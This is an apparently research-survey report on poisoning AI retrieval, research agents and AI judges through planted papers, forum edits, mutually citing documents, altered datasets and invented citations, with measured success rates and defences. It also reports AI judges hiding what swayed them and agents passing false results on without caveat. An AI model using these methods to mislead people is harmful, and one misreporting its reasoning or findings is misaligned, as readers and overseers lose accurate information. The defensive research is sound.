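Graph-based search, which follows links between related documents, returned planted passages least often. The advantage was clearer on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, where every method often returned planted passages. The linked documents were ordinary passages, so the result doesn't directly apply to a citation graph padded with false citations.

Retrieving five results instead of two raised the chance of including at least one planted passage by about nine percentage points. The choice of language model had the largest effect on the answers. The model that was less likely to decline to answer also repeated the planted claim more often.

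The database results measure the effect of repetition, because the second database was a copy of the first. When clean, it added no new evidence, only duplicates of the genuine documents to compete with the planted ones. By the regression's estimates, a system with two poisoned databases gives false answers about two points more often than one with a single poisoned database (6.2 − 4.4 = 1.8). Whether the second source is clean accounts for most of the difference.

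Adding a scholarly index may not provide a source free of planted papers. *Medea*'s agent searches both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, but both can index the same preprint from the same server. Someone who planted a paper there would then get it into both databases without extra work.

### One abstract in a medical knowledge graph

All of these experiments used general questions with short answers. The stakes are higher with scientific text, and some tools that process it build a knowledge graph instead of passing documents to a language model. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software extracts these relations from millions of abstracts and adds a link for each one. A second program places every drug, disease and gene in a mathematical space and ranks drugs by how closely they relate to a disease. Researchers use these rankings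 to look for new uses for existing drugs.

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested whether one false abstract could change a drug's ranking for a disease. Their graph came from 3,818,528 papers and covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They first added a single false link by hand. This raised the share of promoted drugs ranked in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, with 48.2% ranked first.

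An outsider can't edit the graph, so the false link has to come from a paper. The team took real abstracts and swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link. The extraction software accepted at least 30% of these crude fakes. They then built Scorpius, a system that uses language models to write a more natural abstract for a chosen drug and disease. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved the pair from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

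One abstract can have a large effect because the graph has no equivalent of the generation condition. Extraction software only has to recognise that a sentence states a relation. It doesn't compare the sentence with contrary evidence, and a relation can become a link whether one paper reports it or fifty do.

The effect varied in ways that resemble corpus competition. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than well-studied ones, presumably because they have few genuine links to offset the planted ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison. A graph built from bioRxiv preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles, which the team attributes to the quality of the papers. A filter for suspicious links also weakened the effect at its strictest setting.

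A drug's place in the top ten doesn't determine an evaluator's verdict on it. A scientist who saw an unfamiliar drug there would probably look up the evidence and find only one abstract supporting it. An AI evaluator might do the same, or it might treat the ranking itself as a finding. Yang, Xu and colleagues didn't test what people or language models do with the poisoned rankings. They also added the false abstracts to their own copy of the literature, so the study doesn't show how many a journal or preprint server would accept.

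### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tried something similar on the open web. In early 2024 her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. They described it in two blog posts on Medium and in two preprints, posted in late April and early May.

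The team deliberately made the papers absurd. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, so no eye disease would have it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the author's university and its city don't exist. In the papers, the team thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and credited funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. They stated in at least one paper that all of it was made up.

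Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*, gives several examples. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

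Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how material from the web gets into a model's training data, but Copilot probably found the term for its April 2024 answer by searching the web. It answered only weeks after the first blog post and at most a few days after the first preprint, which left very little time for a company to collect the new pages and train a model on them. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that AI systems gave preprints so much weight, since she regards them as "academia's sort of tabloids", but Copilot may have relied on the blog posts alone for this early answer.

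A machine may have been less likely than a human reader to notice the jokes, because they were mostly in the author details, acknowledgements and funding statement. Much of the rest looked professional. A system that reads only abstracts, or 250-word passages chosen for their similarity to a question, could miss all the jokes. Nobody has reported which parts of the papers the chatbots read.

Human authors missed them as well. In November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time, on average 3.1 hours a day for mild cases and 6.6 for severe ones. In discussing this result, the article states that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure",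 and cites one of the fake preprints. (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles.)

The sentence is easy to believe in context because it seems to explain a pattern in data from real patients. It also put the invented disease into a journal, where an evaluator that rejected preprints would still have found it. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and about a week before the *Nature* report. The preprint server has removed both papers.

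This was a demonstration more than a controlled experiment. The published accounts give striking answers but don't report how often a chatbot endorsed the disease or expressed doubt. They do show that the documents worked on commercial products outside a laboratory, and they mention no tuning.

### Questions with no genuine papers

Two absurd preprints and two blog posts succeeded where Chang and colleagues' untuned text failed on every query, partly because the preprints were about the subject people asked about. Another reason may be that bixonimania was an invented word, so no genuine papers competed with the planted texts. This second explanation is an inference that none of these studies tested, though several of their results support it.

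In 2024, only the planted documents contained the word "bixonimania", so a keyword search for it would rank them first. In an embedding search, the closest genuine papers would be about dark circles or eye strain in general, which keeps s_k low and makes the retrieval condition easy to meet without tuning.

The generation condition also becomes easier to meet. PoisonedRAG lost most of its effectiveness when Zhang and colleagues added texts with the correct answer. No such texts exist for an invented disease, because researchers don't write papers to refute a condition they have never heard of. Genuine papers on dark circles don't mention bixonimania, so they can't contradict it, and a model has no earlier knowledge of the word that would conflict with the claim.

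Events after the exposure fit this account. Once *Nature* and other outlets had written about the hoax, a search for the word would return articles calling it fake, and several chatbots began giving corrected answers. But the preprint server also removed the papers, and the companies may have fixed the answers by hand after the bad publicity, so the correction could have other causes.

The symptom questions are harder to explain this way. Doctors have published real research on dark circles, which should have competed with the preprints when people asked about discoloured eyelids without using the invented name. Perhaps few genuine papers connected eyelid colour with blue light, in which case the preprints would have had little competition on questions that combined the two. Competition may also matter less than the inference suggests, and an untuned false paper on a well-studied disease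 might have done nearly as well. Zou and colleagues' plain false paragraphs are some evidence for that, since they competed with genuine documents and still produced false answers 57% to 100% of the time.

A direct test would plant the same false finding twice, once under an invented name and once under an established one, and compare how often each reached the top five results and changed the answer. If the inference is right, an evaluator is most exposed when it assesses something new. A false paper claiming that an established battery coating doubles battery life has to compete with 200 other papers, but one that invents a name for a supposedly new coating may be the only result for that name.

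## Manipulating agents that search in several rounds

A research agent may search dozens of times for a single report, which gives a planted document more chances to be retrieved than it would have in a system that searches once. The agent also bases many of those searches on what it has already read. Suppose an agent investigating the battery coating opens a false paper that credits the doubling to an invented "self-sealing layer". The agent may well search for that term next and, as with "bixonimania", find mostly planted documents. The person who planted them didn't have to guess the user's wording for this second search to find them, because the first document prompted it.

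Repeated searches also make an agent more likely to find a manipulator's page. If each search has a 10% chance of returning the page, 20 independent searches would return it at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real searches on one topic overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But the overlap also helps the manipulator, because a page that ranks well for one question on a topic tends to rank well for others.

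*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies, describes two more ways a false claim can spread. An agent that accepts the claim may restate it in several parts of its report, with a citation each time. If someone publishes the report, other agents can retrieve it as a new source. None of the 34 studies tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product.

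Ordinary errors spread through research runs too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces how one unsupported claim leads to another. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones occurred in the first third of the run. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of 2,790 runs, reports that sticking to an early idea and skipping a check were less common than other mistakes but more likely to accompany failure. However, 36.9% of successful runs also contained errors.

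More searching can also correct an early mistake. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted web pages that praised invented brands and asked agents for shopping advice. With two of their models, they compared an agent that could search repeatedly with one that had to answer after searching once and reading the top pages. Repeated searching made both models less likely to recommend the invented brand, but little better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Whether extra rounds help probably depends on whether the later searches reach independent sources.

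### A few pages behind many reports

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech found that later searches often return the same pages as earlier ones. They studied sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, and gave 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel an internet contract, and many were rewordings of one another.

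User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of these came from Reddit. STORM retrieved 163 user-written pages for more than one question on the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. The number of recurring pages depended heavily on the topic. STORM had 48 about cancelling one company's internet service, but only one about weight-loss supplements.

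Someone who wants to influence a whole topic can therefore add a comment to a page that agents already retrieve, instead of trying to make a new page rank well. To test this without editing live web pages, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. Their software changed the results only if they included a chosen page, adding about 13 words promoting an invented product, restaurant or service to that page's short extract.

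| Agent | Pages altered | Runs that retrieved an altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Same, only runs that retrieved an altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 32.8% | 41.7% |

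The study's best-known result, 38% to 51%, is in the last column. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* makes clear that this range covers only the runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs with one altered page, the rate was 22% to 37%.

Co-STORM was the easiest to influence once it had retrieved the page, because it adds every search extract to its notes. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which filtered out some of the added text. Results also varied by topic. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance company in every report and an invented cryptocurrency in none. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these differences are rough.

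A search extract is about 25 words long, so the added words made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and each altered thread ended with a promotional passage of about 130 words. With three altered threads, these passages made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved. The invented entity still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports from runs that retrieved an altered thread, or 18% to 31% of all reports.

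The second test is more persuasive because the first assumed that a search engine's extract of a page would include a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The search engine chooses which part of the page to show, and it may leave that comment out.

Both tests also assume that the comment survives moderation and that the search engine indexes it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Zhang and colleagues picked topics on which people often consult forums, so their rates don't apply to research questions in general. ScholarPeer wouldn't read the forum threads, because it accepts only papers from leading conferences and arXiv.

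### Commercial products and online communities

Zhang and colleagues asked two commercial products the same 176 questions and examined their citations. They didn't attack the products, because that would have required posting false content on the live web. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, but only three (0.4%) of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, though OpenAI's agent may have used such pages without citing them.

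Blocking eight sites with user-written content stops this attack. When the team tried it on Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though that score may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. Filters that look for unnatural text did not help. A language model wrote the promotional passages, and they read more smoothly than what real users write, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine comments.

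Some online communities were already dealing with real attempts. By June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They moved these discussions into weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). The ban came shortly after the Cornell Tech team released its paper, but the moderators, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, said the reason was that companies were using the forum to influence AI search engines.

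A moderator later described one suspected case to 404 Media, which reported it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted replies. The moderator believed that the app's makers had started the thread and used bots to comment on it. Reddit replied that it has detected fake activity for 20 years and that such tactics can backfire when users notice them. These accounts are good evidence that companies try to influence AI answers, but they don't show how often the attempts succeed.

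Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and similar substances. The agent retrieved an altered extract for 99 of the questions, and 46 of its reports, or 10%, mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

### Planted documents that support one another

While the Cornell Tech attack adds one claim to a page of genuine discussion, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, studied sets of new documents that seem to confirm each other. For each of 25 research questions, they prepared five documents that argued for a false account of the subject. The later documents treated the earlier ones as established findings, so the set read like separate research reaching the same conclusion.

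This resembles a citation cartel, because a small group of documents creates the appearance of wide agreement by citing others in the group. But these references are meant to persuade the model that reads the text, not to raise citation counts, so they would work even if no index counted them. They also run only from later documents to earlier ones, so the test by Fister and colleagues, which looks for heavy citation in both directions, would miss them. One person can write the whole set, whereas a cartel needs several members.

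Pan and colleagues added the documents to real web results for GPT Researcher, an open-source agent. A scoring formula then selected which results the agent would read, so each planted document had to displace a genuine one to meet the retrieval condition.

A long report can be false in some places and sound in others, so the team devised a graded measure called PRISM. A language model takes 30 claims from the report, checks whether each one matches a claim in the planted documents, and sorts the claims by type. A plain fact has a weight of 4, a recommendation 5, a comparative judgment 6, and a claim about cause and effect 7. A framing claim, which shapes how the reader sees the whole subject, has a weight of 8.

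PRISM = (total weight of the claims that match planted ones) / (total weight of all 30 claims)

Suppose a simplified battery report makes two factual claims, weighted 4 each, one causal claim, weighted 7, and one framing claim, weighted 8, for a total of 23. PRISM is 7/23, or 30%, if only the causal claim matches a planted one, and 4/23, or 17%, if only one factual claim does. Human reviewers agreed with the model's matching for about 95% of 300 claims. The team chose the weights itself, and nobody has checked them against how real readers respond.

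With all five documents planted, the average PRISM score was 26.4%, meaning that about a quarter of the reports' weighted content matched the false account, not that a quarter of the reports were wrong. Forecasts of future trends were the most affected, at 35.1%, and comparisons of methods the least, at 14.2%.

On a subset of ten questions, the full set of documents scored 38.5%. The score was 27.9% when each document still supported its own claim but didn't build on the others, so the links between the documents seem to add about 11 points.

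Pan and colleagues also tested whether the planted documents did their damage by changing the agent's plan (its list of sub-questions) or simply by being numerous. They saved plans from runs with one and with five planted documents, then reused each plan with one or five available to the search. The table gives the PRISM scores.

| Where the plan came from | One document available | Five documents available |
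|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first plan, four more planted documents made no difference, probably because the sub-questions rarely led to them. The second plan raised the score even when only one document was available. The bottom-right cell nearly repeats the main test, which gave 26.4%, so a gap of three points may be due to chance. The gap between the two plans is much larger.

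With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% and didn't rise steadily with extra rounds of research. But deeper runs stated more of the false content as plain fact, which is harder for a reader to notice, while shallow runs tended to present it as a way of looking at the subject.

### Tying follow-up questions to the original one

If most of the harm comes through the agent's plan, a defence can try to keep that plan focused on the user's question. Pan and colleagues' defence, root query anchoring, reminds the agent of the original question whenever it writes follow-up questions or extracts findings. On the ten-question subset, this cut PRISM from 38.5% to 18.3%. The next-best defence they tried, retrieving more documents, cut it to 23.9%. Anchoring also raised a standard score for report quality from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the reports stayed closer to the subject.

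The attack was much weaker on two other open-source agents. Anchoring lowered the average score from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow. Scores varied so much across the ten questions that these averages are only a rough guide.

Anchoring does little against false content that stays on the subject. Luo and colleagues tested planted pages that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing the options the user had asked about. In 3,520 simulated runs, these pages made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, and anchoring failed to prevent this. A likely reason is that a follow-up question about the new criterion is still relevant to the original question.

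Pan and colleagues call their web results an upper bound because the simulation ignored site reputation and spam filters. Their agent also used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The problem persists in newer models. Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on 120 shopping questions, presenting the same false claim about an invented brand either as a bare assertion or with apparent support such as ratings, certificates and user reports.

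The apparent support lowered the models' average score for recognising unreliable evidence from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. Eight of the ten models also recommended the invented brand more often. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 29.7% to 51.6% of the runs in which it saw a planted page about the brand. With a prompt that warned about false content, the share of runs in which agents obtained independent evidence rose from about 2% to 17%. Even with the warning, they endorsed the brand in 38.6% of runs when the claim had apparent support and 28.6% when it had none.

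### Altered data in honest research

An altered dataset can also mislead an agent, which then works out the false result itself. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested agents that find data, analyse them and write up the findings. They started from real datasets on five subjects: discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates in Europe, traffic stops by race in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI use on motivation.

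One team member made two altered versions of each dataset, one that contradicted what the original supported and one that exaggerated it. Each version came with a misleading description. Another member independently wrote the research prompts, none of which mentioned a particular dataset. Three agent systems each ran every combination of the five subjects, two versions and three prompts five times, for a total of 450 runs.

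The agents downloaded the altered data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, false results reached the write-up without any caveat or sign that the agent had noticed a problem. In 9.78%, the false results came with a caveat or a partial warning. Agents flagged something wrong with the data in only 6.0% of runs (27), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error.

| Agent system | False results with no caveat | Problem flagged |
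|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |

Contradicting the original finding worked about as well as exaggerating it, so a manipulator could push in either direction. The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.3% with the simplest of the three prompts to 26.7% with the most critical one. But that prompt didn't reliably make agents better at spotting the altered data, and part of the improvement came from runs in which the agent never downloaded the dataset.

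Finding the genuine dataset as well as the altered version didn't always help agents. Some questioned the genuine dataset's methods because of criticism in the altered version's description. One reported that the altered study was preregistered, with its plan published in advance, although no such plan existed.

Honest researchers spread altered data when they publish results based on it. Suppose three research groups ask their agents about the battery coating, and all three agents download the same altered test data. Each group runs its own analysis and publishes under its own name. The person who altered the data can then cite three "independent" studies without having written any of them. An AI evaluator that finds the papers would see real authors at real universities and no unusual pattern of citations among the papers. It would have to check where each group got its data to discover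 that the studies share a source.

Gyevnár and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry's efforts to create doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Companies that manipulated research paid ghostwriters and recruited academics to sign the papers. With altered data, researchers would do the work unknowingly and for free. But the experiment ended with the agents' write-ups, so it didn't test how often a human researcher would catch the error before publishing.

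The five subjects are all social questions on which the evidence is often disputed, and agents might be harder to mislead with altered data in a field with settled answers. To keep false data off the public web, the team stored the datasets privately and gave the agents a search tool that listed them alongside public ones. The agents were told to try this tool first, which may have made them more likely to look for datasets, though they still looked for them in spot checks without that instruction. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

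The team then tried two defences. When they told the agent to behave like a rigorous, honest scientist, 16.7% of runs still produced false results without a caveat. Having the agent audit the data worked much better. It looked for credible papers that used each dataset, checked signs of popularity such as downloads, ran simple statistics, compared the dataset with related ones and considered whether someone had tampered with it. None of the 150 audited runs produced false results without a caveat, though 8.7% produced them with one. Agents flagged the altered data in 77.3% of the audited runs, and in three cases they wrongly advised against using a genuine dataset.

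Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor that the audit would rate the altered data as high-risk, followed by statistical oddities such as impossible values. A forger who kept the figures plausible and close to published data might therefore get past the audit more often, but would have less room to change the result.

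## What manipulated literature does to an AI judge's verdict

A research agent can report a doubtful result with a caveat, but an AI judge has to turn what it reads into a score or a decision. For example, a funder might ask an AI judge to assess a laboratory's proposal to improve the battery coating. The judge has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim that the coating doubles battery life, whether the proposed improvement is new, and whether the work is important. It may use the same five papers for all three verdicts, but each verdict depends on a different aspect of them.

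| Verdict | What it depends on | Manipulation | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the claim? | How many papers agree and disagree | Three false papers report a doubling | Support rises from two papers in five to four in five |
| Is the idea new? | The closest earlier paper | A competitor plants one paper that already contains the idea | The idea looks old |
| Is the work important? | Signs of attention, such as citations | Someone buys 60 citations | A little-known paper looks influential |

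In principle, a verdict on novelty takes the fewest planted papers to change. An idea is new only if no earlier paper contains it, so one planted paper is enough, even if 199 others never mention the idea. A verdict on whether a claim holds takes more, because genuine papers can outweigh false ones. Citations alone can make a paper look more important, without any false statements. Language models don't follow these rules strictly, though, and researchers have tested verdicts on whether a claim holds far more than verdicts on novelty or importance.

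### Whether the evidence supports a claim

The early experiments tested automated fact-checkers that predate ChatGPT. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used FEVER, a standard set of claims that systems check against Wikipedia. A fact-checker retrieves sentences and labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The team had a language model write ten false articles for each claim and added them to more than five million real Wikipedia passages. The main test used claims that the real evidence either refuted or left open. The table gives the share of claims that each of three fact-checkers labelled correctly.

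| Fact-checker | Real evidence | One planted sentence retrieved | All planted articles available | Planted articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% | 29.1% |

For two of the systems, a single planted sentence caused most of the drop in score. These systems switched many of their correct labels to "supported", as a manipulator would want. Putting random real sentences in the same places lowered the score by only about 7 points, so the displacement of useful sentences probably explains only a small part of the drop.

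Claims that the real evidence left open were the most vulnerable. MLA's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 31.9% on these claims, but only from 78.7% to 71.8% on refuted claims. This fits the earlier inference that an invented disease is easy to plant because no genuine paper contradicts it.

Du and colleagues also added 74 million documents from a collection of online media, and accuracy fell by only about 3 points. There were far fewer planted articles, but they did more harm, probably because each had a claim as its title and so matched that claim closely.

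Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguish planting false evidence from hiding real evidence. They hid evidence by rewording or altering the relevant sentences until the system could no longer find or use them. The verdict then usually became "not enough information", even for true claims. An attacker must replace the original text to hide evidence but only needs to add text to plant it. Planted evidence could sway the system even when the original evidence was still there, but it had little success against true claims.

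For these systems, hiding the evidence for a true finding would therefore have been a better way to discredit it than planting evidence against it. Few people can edit a published battery paper, but someone could push it out of the top five results by buying citations for competing papers.

These fact-checkers used models much smaller than today's, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current judge would perform. But the weakness has lasted. In the shopping tests on research agents, models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 still endorsed invented brands based on planted pages.

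### References that don't exist

A false claim often comes with references, and several experiments have tested whether the references alone make a judge favour it. In an early experiment, Ye, Wang and colleagues (*Justice or Prejudice?*, 2024) added an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs and gave the pairs to six judges. ChatGPT changed its choice in 33.8% of pairs and GPT-4-Turbo in 15.4%.

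AI judges sometimes change their choices even when the text they are judging stays the same. When they judged a wider set of pairs twice, ChatGPT changed its choice in 9.4% of cases and GPT-4-Turbo in 14.4%. Compared with these rates, the invented citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and hardly any on GPT-4-Turbo. With the citation added, the other four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, changed their choices 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did by chance.

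Newer judges have the same bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. They had a language model add invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers and make the correct ones less impressive. In a companion test on questions from the same collection, the wrong answers sounded more confident but had no invented studies or institutions. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer from a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

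| Judge | Wrong answer sounds confident | Wrong answer has invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The main results don't include the judges' accuracy on untouched answers, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. But the high scores in the first column suggest that the questions weren't too hard for these judges, and that the citations caused most of the errors in the second column.

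The benefit of the warning is harder to interpret. In this test, unlike in real literature, the correct answer never had citations, so a judge that distrusted all citations would have scored well without checking any.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) shows the risk of too much distrust. It tested seven models on true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. Invented citations on true claims raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 32.1% to 47.1%. On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rate for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, raised it slightly for three others and barely changed it for the last.

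An invented reference therefore doesn't reliably make a model more likely to accept a claim, and it seems to make some models less likely to. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, which may have made them look suspicious. Khurana and colleagues measured errors in the models' answers, not scores from a judge. Still, their result suggests that the careless invented references now spreading through honest papers could lead an evaluator to reject true findings.

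In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how four open-weight judges chose between answers to scientific questions when they couldn't look up the sources. On the larger of two datasets, with 12,249 comparisons, the judges favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources. Answers one standard deviation higher in variety were 5 to 8 points more likely to win, compared with about 2 points when human experts judged. The total number of citations had no consistent effect. If the link is causal, three planted papers cited once each would help a false answer more than one planted paper cited three times.

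Hou and colleagues then damaged some of the reference lists in the smaller dataset. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the years made judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Plausible but wrong years reduced this preference more than years in the future did, which would be surprising if the judges were checking for errors. A planted document would probably avoid this penalty, since its title, date and web address all match.

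A judge's written reasons may not reveal any of this. Ye and colleagues describe a judge that openly favoured answers with citations, but the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) rarely mentioned the labels that influenced them when they explained their choices. They preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's or a language model's, and newer answers to older ones.

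### Whether an idea is new

A planted paper can make a rival's idea look unoriginal, but the closest evidence is indirect. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI judge took a citation as a sign that an idea lacked originality. Letting the judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. If other judges behave this way, a competitor may not need to plant a paper that contains the rival's idea, because a reviewer could have a similar effect by forcing the rival to cite a loosely related paper.

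Reworded preprints like those found on SSRN could also mislead a judge. Suppose the battery laboratory posts a preprint in January and submits the paper to a conference in May. In March, somebody posts a reworded copy under invented names. The copy predates the submission, so ScholarPeer's date filter wouldn't exclude it. A judge could then mistake the copy for another group's earlier work on the same idea. To recognize it as a copy, the judge would have to trace the idea back to the January preprint and know that the preprint was the laboratory's.

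Such copies are quick to make. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a demonstration by Maupin and colleagues that produced three differently worded biomedical manuscripts in about two hours each. None was similar enough to any single source to trigger a plagiarism warning.

Authors can also make their ideas look newer by how they describe earlier work. Wang and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback without changing the scientific evidence. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten across three reviewer models, and changes to the descriptions of related work were among the most effective. A judge with a search tool could check those descriptions against the literature, but the accuracy of the check would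 depend on the papers it retrieved.

### Whether work is important

If developers train an AI judge on citations, those citations can affect its verdict before it reads anything. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model called Scientific Judge on citation data to predict which research will have more impact. Scientific Judge then provides the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that the judge rates highly.

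The paper doesn't test what happens when some of the citations are false, but they would likely mislead the judge. Suppose the training data include two cancer papers on the same subject from the same year, a genuine one with 40 honest citations and a paper mill's product with 30. If the mill adds 20 false citations to its own paper, that paper leads by 50 to 40, and the judge learns to prefer it. Matching papers by topic and date doesn't correct this, because the mill adds citations to only one of the two.

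With enough such pairs, the judge could learn to favour the formulaic titles and abstracts that mill papers share. It would then overrate new papers written in that style even if nobody had bought citations for them. Removing the false citations from the index wouldn't change the judge unless its developers also retrained it. How serious this is depends on how many training pairs the false citations reverse, and nobody seems to have measured that number.

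Even unmanipulated citation counts are a limited guide to quality. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared them with reviewers' scores for accepted conference papers and found only a weak correlation, which disappeared in some fields.

### Papers without experiments

An evaluator that trusts only leading venues relies on their reviewers to keep false papers out, and AI now takes part in the reviewing. Wang and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 papers in its full review an AI-written report. The reports contained no scores or recommendations.

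*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers with no real experiments behind them. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics with invented results, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored them. To set acceptance thresholds, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. They chose a strict threshold to bring the panel's acceptance rate close to the conference's own, 31.7%. A looser threshold was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

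| Main feature of the invented papers | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | Papers that raised integrity concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
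| All of these | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Every kind of invented paper did at least as well as real submissions to the conference. Reviewers often flagged a problem and gave a high score anyway. Even when o4-mini raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it scored the paper high enough for acceptance at least half the time. Yin and colleagues asked judges to reconsider their choices. The judges typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that their original choices were unbiased.

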